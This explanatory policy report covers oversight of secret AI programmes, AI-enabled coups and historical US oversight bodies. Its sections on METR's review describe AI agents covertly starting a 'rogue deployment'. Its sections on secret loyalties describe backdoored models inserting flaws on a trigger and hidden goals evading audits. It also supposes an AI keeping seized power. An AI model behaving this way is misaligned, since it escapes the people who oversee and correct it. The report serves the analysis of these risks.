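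The largest outside review so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered models that the public could not use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

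That review shows that outsiders can examine confidential models without making them public, but it depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or that mattered little to its conclusions. Most outsiders have less access. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* found that the AI field lacks a culture of reporting flaws and that independent testers have no legal protection.

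Outside testing also carries risks, because testers sometimes need a model with weaker safeguards or a connection to the internet, and a poorly isolated test could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles such tests, including how partners isolate the models and when they must stop testing.

### Safety measures for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed seven safety measures for a centralised American project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Most of the measures could operate inside a classified programme, though Hastings-Woodhouse does not sort them by how well they would work in secret.

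| Measure | How it would work | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical staff report dangerous abilities and can challenge decisions | Works inside, but dissenters cannot appeal to the public |
| Emergency pauses | Staff can stop a training run | Works |
| Expert board | Civilian experts approve or block major steps | Needs outsiders with clearance |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the danger | Works inside, but the public sees only edited findings |
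| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for emergencies | Works |
| Verification research | Scientists develop ways to check international agreements | Needs outsiders, ideally foreign ones too |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how much AI may speed up the work | Works, but outsiders cannot check it |

Staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in delivering warnings from nine and a half hours to less than one.

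Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. Keeping it halted would require a written justification within about an hour, and approval from increasingly senior people as time passed. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly. Before major steps, such as starting pretraining or using a new model inside the project, the builders would have to give the board evidence that the step was safe. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board.

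Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel of experts, modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. The law protects contractors who report a danger only if it is "substantial and specific", which is hard to prove for a disaster that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

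A separate office would track foreign progress, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. Automated research would be limited because if AI made the project 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review its work.

Verification researchers could work outside the core project with lighter security clearances, because their technology would not reveal how to build advanced AI. They could even cooperate with a rival, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions.

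Most of these measures help only after someone inside has noticed a problem. To find problems that insiders miss, the project would need more reviewers. It could clear a few outsiders to see everything and let them publish a judgment that leaves out the secrets. METR (2026) did something similar with another Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. It read the full text, then assessed whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version and whether the missing parts mattered. In a classified project, though, the government would choose the reviewers and could stop them from publishing their conclusions.

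AI Futures Project wants developers to publish what their best internal models can do and why they think the models are safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under close monitoring. The weights would stay secret. It estimates that this would multiply the brainpower devoted to checking for danger by a factor of 10 to 1,000, though that range is a guess. A project that admitted so many people could not remain secret in any useful sense.

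Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that it may not be possible to show convincingly that AI much more advanced than today's is safe. A project that kept to these rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat China would be under strong pressure to break the rules.

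## How control of the only advanced AI could be abused, and what could check it

An AI that does exactly what its operators want is still dangerous if they want power they have no right to. A government with the only advanced AI could use it against its own citizens, and the officials who control the AI could use it against the rest of the government. Until now, anyone attempting either has needed many people to cooperate.

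### Why rulers depend on obedience

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Special forces officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out, but the soldiers did not. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

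Disobedience does not always stop a ruler. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and found other officers to lead the troops. But a ruler who has to replace thousands of reluctant people at once may run out of time.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle for a small group in a government, an army or an AI company. They worry about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to very capable AI. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discussed the argument in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

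### From monopoly to political power

A government could replace its staff with AI gradually and for ordinary reasons. AI might sort tax records and intelligence reports at first, later draft orders, and eventually operate most of the army's drones. Each change could save money or lives. But each one would also leave fewer officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order or tell a newspaper about it. A president could also ask for AI systems that obey presidential orders without question, and defend this as normal military discipline.

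Surveillance needs much less advanced AI. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and they still could not read everything. Suppose a state used a language model to read everything that 340 million people wrote or said on the telephone. At 5,000 words per person per day, that would be 1.7 trillion words a day, or about 2.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price that companies have charged for small models, the reading would cost about $83 million a year. Collecting and transcribing the material would cost more, and a small model would make many mistakes, but the state would no longer need a huge staff to watch everyone.

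Exclusive access would give the few people in charge an advantage over everyone else in the state. A project with enough chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model at once. Its leaders could use them to search for compromising material on opponents, break into the army's communications or plan a takeover. Lawmakers, judges and journalists would be less likely to notice such abuses because they would have weaker models or none. In a competitive market, they could buy much the same AI as the plotters.

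A secret loyalty is a hidden bias in an AI system towards the interests of one person or group. The system might obey the law in every test and serve that person or group only after a signal or in a crisis. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built a crude version of such hidden behaviour by training models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

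Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden goal. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to have one. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not. In a monopoly, the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model might also decide which auditors saw its weights. The loyalty could even spread from one generation of models to the next if AI systems did most of the training of their successors.

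### Doubts about the coup argument

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and building enough machines to replace most of them would take years and attract attention. But a force that could hold the capital for a few days might be enough for plotters if everyone else concluded that resistance was hopeless.

The danger also depends on the size of the lead. A model a few months ahead of the public ones would not normally let anyone overpower an army. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a period when AI does most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then mean a very large difference in ability. Foreign states with nuclear weapons would still limit what the plotters could do abroad, though not necessarily at home.

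AI systems might also refuse to take part. Developers can train a model to reject plainly illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues want governments to require this of military AI. Such a model could refuse more reliably than soldiers, since it has no family to threaten and every copy would respond the same way. But whoever controls the training could also make every copy compliant at once. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may object to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons even when nobody is planning a coup.

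A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it while it did. An AI with goals of its own could then keep the power instead of handing it over. This risk ought to deter careful plotters, but it would make a coup attempt even more dangerous for everyone else if reckless plotters went ahead.

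A full takeover would require a large lead and machines that no government is known to have. Spying on political opponents requires neither, and American agencies did it long before they had AI.

### One Western project or several

In an analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western AGI project with having several, weighing the danger of concentrated power against the effects on racing and security.

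A single project would not have to race Western rivals. But competing companies have reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products, and governments could regulate their race. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage, but China might respond by pooling its own compute or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down.

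Hadshar and Davidson expected centralisation to protect dangerous models better against less capable thieves than against China, because a single project would be better guarded but also attacked more heavily.

They worried most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, and no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can follow one project more closely than five. Congress could write rules against all this. But a monopoly would share good models only because a policy required it, and the government could reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good models to survive.

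They thought centralisation would probably do more harm than good, because it makes a coup and permanent dictatorship more likely, but they were very uncertain. They thought that how the projects were designed mattered more than how many there were. They also doubted that the market would inevitably produce a single developer. If sales of AI come to more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can split the market and both make a profit.

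Whether it is better to have one project or several depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control, a risk that Hadshar and Davidson put below 10%. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If a single escaped AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, this is a good reason to have fewer projects.

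More projects also mean more attempts to find a reliable way to control AI. If each independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 92%. That helps only if the successful project shares its method and the others adopt it in time, and companies do not readily give valuable research to competitors. Two or three projects might be a reasonable compromise, since they could check each other without adding as much risk as five or six.

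Security could also change the conclusion. Hadshar and Davidson assumed the government could protect several projects well enough, but said they were not experts on this. If it could protect only one, the case for centralising would be much stronger.

### Elected governments and private companies

Many people would rather have an elected government than a company control advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes this argument for a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI could dominate the world. In a company, the chief executive or the board would probably decide whom the AI obeys, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board stayed in control, it would answer to large shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democracy is the best way of governing political power that anyone has tried. The government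 would also probably intervene in a company's project eventually, and might do it badly if it had to hurry.

Having several companies develop advanced AI does not necessarily spread power widely. As of December 2026, only three companies made the strongest models. A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model as easily as an official could, and could use competition as an excuse to skip the checks that might reveal it.

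However, a company is less likely than a government to use its AI to take control of the world, as Forethought also points out. The company's government can monitor it, has far more force, and can take it over. Nobody inside the country has that kind of power over the government's own project.

Voters cannot hold a government responsible for an AI programme they have never heard of, so secrecy takes away much of the advantage of elected control. The programme would still answer to any lawmakers, judges and inspectors with access to it. American oversight of earlier secret programmes gives some idea of how much abuse these overseers would catch.

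### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 to supervise the new Atomic Energy Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that scholars have called the committee probably the most powerful in congressional history. Its 18 members came from both chambers and handled every bill on atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1951, it also had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait 30 days before acting on them, including any plan to exchange secret nuclear data with another country.

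The committee used these powers. Its members heard about decisions while officials were still making them, so they could change a plan before it took effect. When Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld information in the 1950s, they fought him, and he declined another term in 1958. In 1957 they held public hearings on radioactive fallout, six years after the government began testing bombs in Nevada.

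But the committee's members also wanted the nuclear programme to grow, and worked so closely with the commission that one complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee's monopoly on information also kept other lawmakers ignorant. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

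Some abuses stayed secret for decades. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the government's atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, part of a presidential advisory committee's report on radiation experiments, an official warned in 1947 that releasing a paper on the injections could bring "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. Directors at the Argonne laboratory thought that releasing it would not harm the national interest, but the Atomic Energy Commission kept it secret. A later report became the basis for widely used plutonium safety rules, but it was unavailable to the public until 1971.

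Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, as concern grew about nuclear safety and the spread of weapons. A House subcommittee published an account of the injections in 1986. President Clinton appointed the advisory committee in 1994, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Final Report*.

A congressional committee on secret AI would need as much access to information as the joint committee had. It would also need members willing to stop the programme, which would be hard to ensure if Congress had started the programme to beat China.

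### The Church Committee

In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had illegally spied on antiwar groups, as Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) recounts. The next month, the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies.

The committee exposed two secret NSA programmes, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Under SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945. Under MINARET, the NSA searched messages for the names of Americans on a watch list, including civil rights and antiwar activists. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, a lawyer who worked for the committee, recalls that an early clue came from CIA papers mentioning a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams.

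The committee also documented COINTELPRO, an FBI campaign to disrupt political groups. The public already knew about it because activists had burgled an FBI office in 1971 and mailed the files to newspapers.

The Church Committee published its findings in 1976, including *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*. In its chapter on the NSA, the committee noted that only orders from the executive branch, not a statute, defined the agency's duties. It warned that the agency's technology "could be turned against the American people".

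Many rules for government AI are weak because a president can replace them. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), points out that President Trump's June memorandum replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses, listed others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. The new memorandum requires agencies to respect the law and civil liberties but contains no such framework.

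After the Church investigation, both chambers of Congress created permanent intelligence committees. The committees' rules entitle them to be "fully and currently informed", the same words that had given the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy much of its power.

### The surveillance court and the 2013 disclosures

In 1978 Congress also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 they refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications. This low refusal rate makes the court look more compliant than it was, because officials often changed an application to satisfy a judge. In one three-month period in 2013, the court's review led to substantial changes in about 24% of cases.

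The court caught some serious violations. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that part of another programme was unconstitutional because it collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The judges learned of both problems from the government, and the public did not see the rulings until 2013.

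The court was less effective at questioning whole programmes. In 2006 it approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records without writing an opinion on whether the law allowed it. It wrote one only after Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

Some members of Congress had known about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and objected, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so publicly. After Snowden's leaks, Congress had to debate the programme openly, and it ended bulk collection in 2015.

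| What came to light | Time since it began | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| FBI campaign against political groups | 15 years | Burglars sent files to the press |
| Copying of international telegrams | 30 years | A Senate inquiry that followed a newspaper story |
| Misuse of the phone-number list | More than 2½ years | The government told the court |
| Bulk collection of phone records | Almost 12 years | A contractor leaked documents |

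The fastest of these discoveries came through an official channel, but it concerned rule-breaking within a programme the court had approved. The public learned about the other three programmes because somebody broke the law or talked to a reporter. A secret AI programme may not be exposed this way, because very few people would be able to leak if a few dozen people and a large number of AI agents did all the work.

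The executive also controls what outsiders see, as the lawsuit over the secret testing framework showed.

### Limiting the monopoly to pretraining

If oversight is this unreliable, giving the programme less power to abuse may be safer. Hadshar and Davidson suggested a single project that would only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access to everyone else.

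The project would then have no customers of its own to exploit. Companies that received the weights could also search them for hidden loyalties, with the kind of access that the successful teams had in Anthropic's exercise. But the project would still have the newest model before anyone else. Its leaders could secretly adapt that model for their own purposes, using much less computing than pretraining took. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the project's own computers, even if the companies could examine everything it released.

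Hadshar and Davidson also proposed limiting any one developer's lead by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best model. Effective compute counts an improvement in training methods as if it were extra computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that methods become about three times as efficient each year. At those rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so the rule would allow a lead of about 11 months. If AI research progressed ten times faster, the rule would cut the lead to about one month, which is useful because an 11-month lead would be far more dangerous at that speed.

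### Sharing control among allies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that several democracies would control jointly. Of the nine proposed founding members, five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it.

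The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

The founders would also encrypt the weights so that at least six of them had to cooperate to unlock them. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 could do this. The project hides the key as the value of a polynomial at zero, where the polynomial has the form

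key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder receives the value at a different point. Six values are enough to work out all six unknowns, including the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, five values reveal nothing about it, because every possible key still fits them equally well.

Encryption protects the weights only while they are in storage. A chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. The plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. American troops could occupy a site and disconnect its switch, but they could hardly do so without the allies noticing. The allies could retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment, such as the most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company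 ASML makes.

The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* cites it as proof that countries can build an important technology together. Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in 1973, four years after negotiations on them began, which might be too slow for AI. Intelsat is also a poor test of whether the United States would keep sharing control of AGI, because no member could have used its satellites to dominate the others.

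Shared control would also probably slow decisions and give more people a chance to leak secrets. The project would still be a monopoly to everyone outside it. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have little say. Forethought defends limiting control to democracies partly by citing a survey of 24 countries. In it, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

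The proposal is tentative, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as unfinished, with no plans to continue it. The proposal's best feature is that a would-be dictator would need help from several foreign governments. A purely American check lacks this protection because a president can pressure American officials in ways that would not work on the prime minister of Japan.

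### Protecting people who speak up

An American who works on a classified programme can lawfully complain to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, or, through approved channels, to the congressional intelligence committees. The law gives people who do this some protection against retaliation, but none to those who give secrets to a newspaper.

Official channels for complaints can fail. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress until after the dispute had become public, although the inspector general believed the law required him to pass it on. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A secret AI programme should therefore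 give its staff more than one place to complain, including at least one that the president cannot close.

Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to give a centralised project's expert board binding legal authority, and the project to plan in detail how it would respond if insiders tried to seize power. The board would be useful only if its members could refuse a president without losing their jobs. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while lawsuits over their dismissal continued, so writing the board's independence into law may not be enough.

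Congress and the courts could also have access to the AI. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to be able to use the most capable systems, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage. Congressional investigators could use the programme's model to search millions of pages of training records for signs of a secret loyalty, which would take human staff too long. But they would first need to test the model themselves, because a model with a secret loyalty might hide the evidence.
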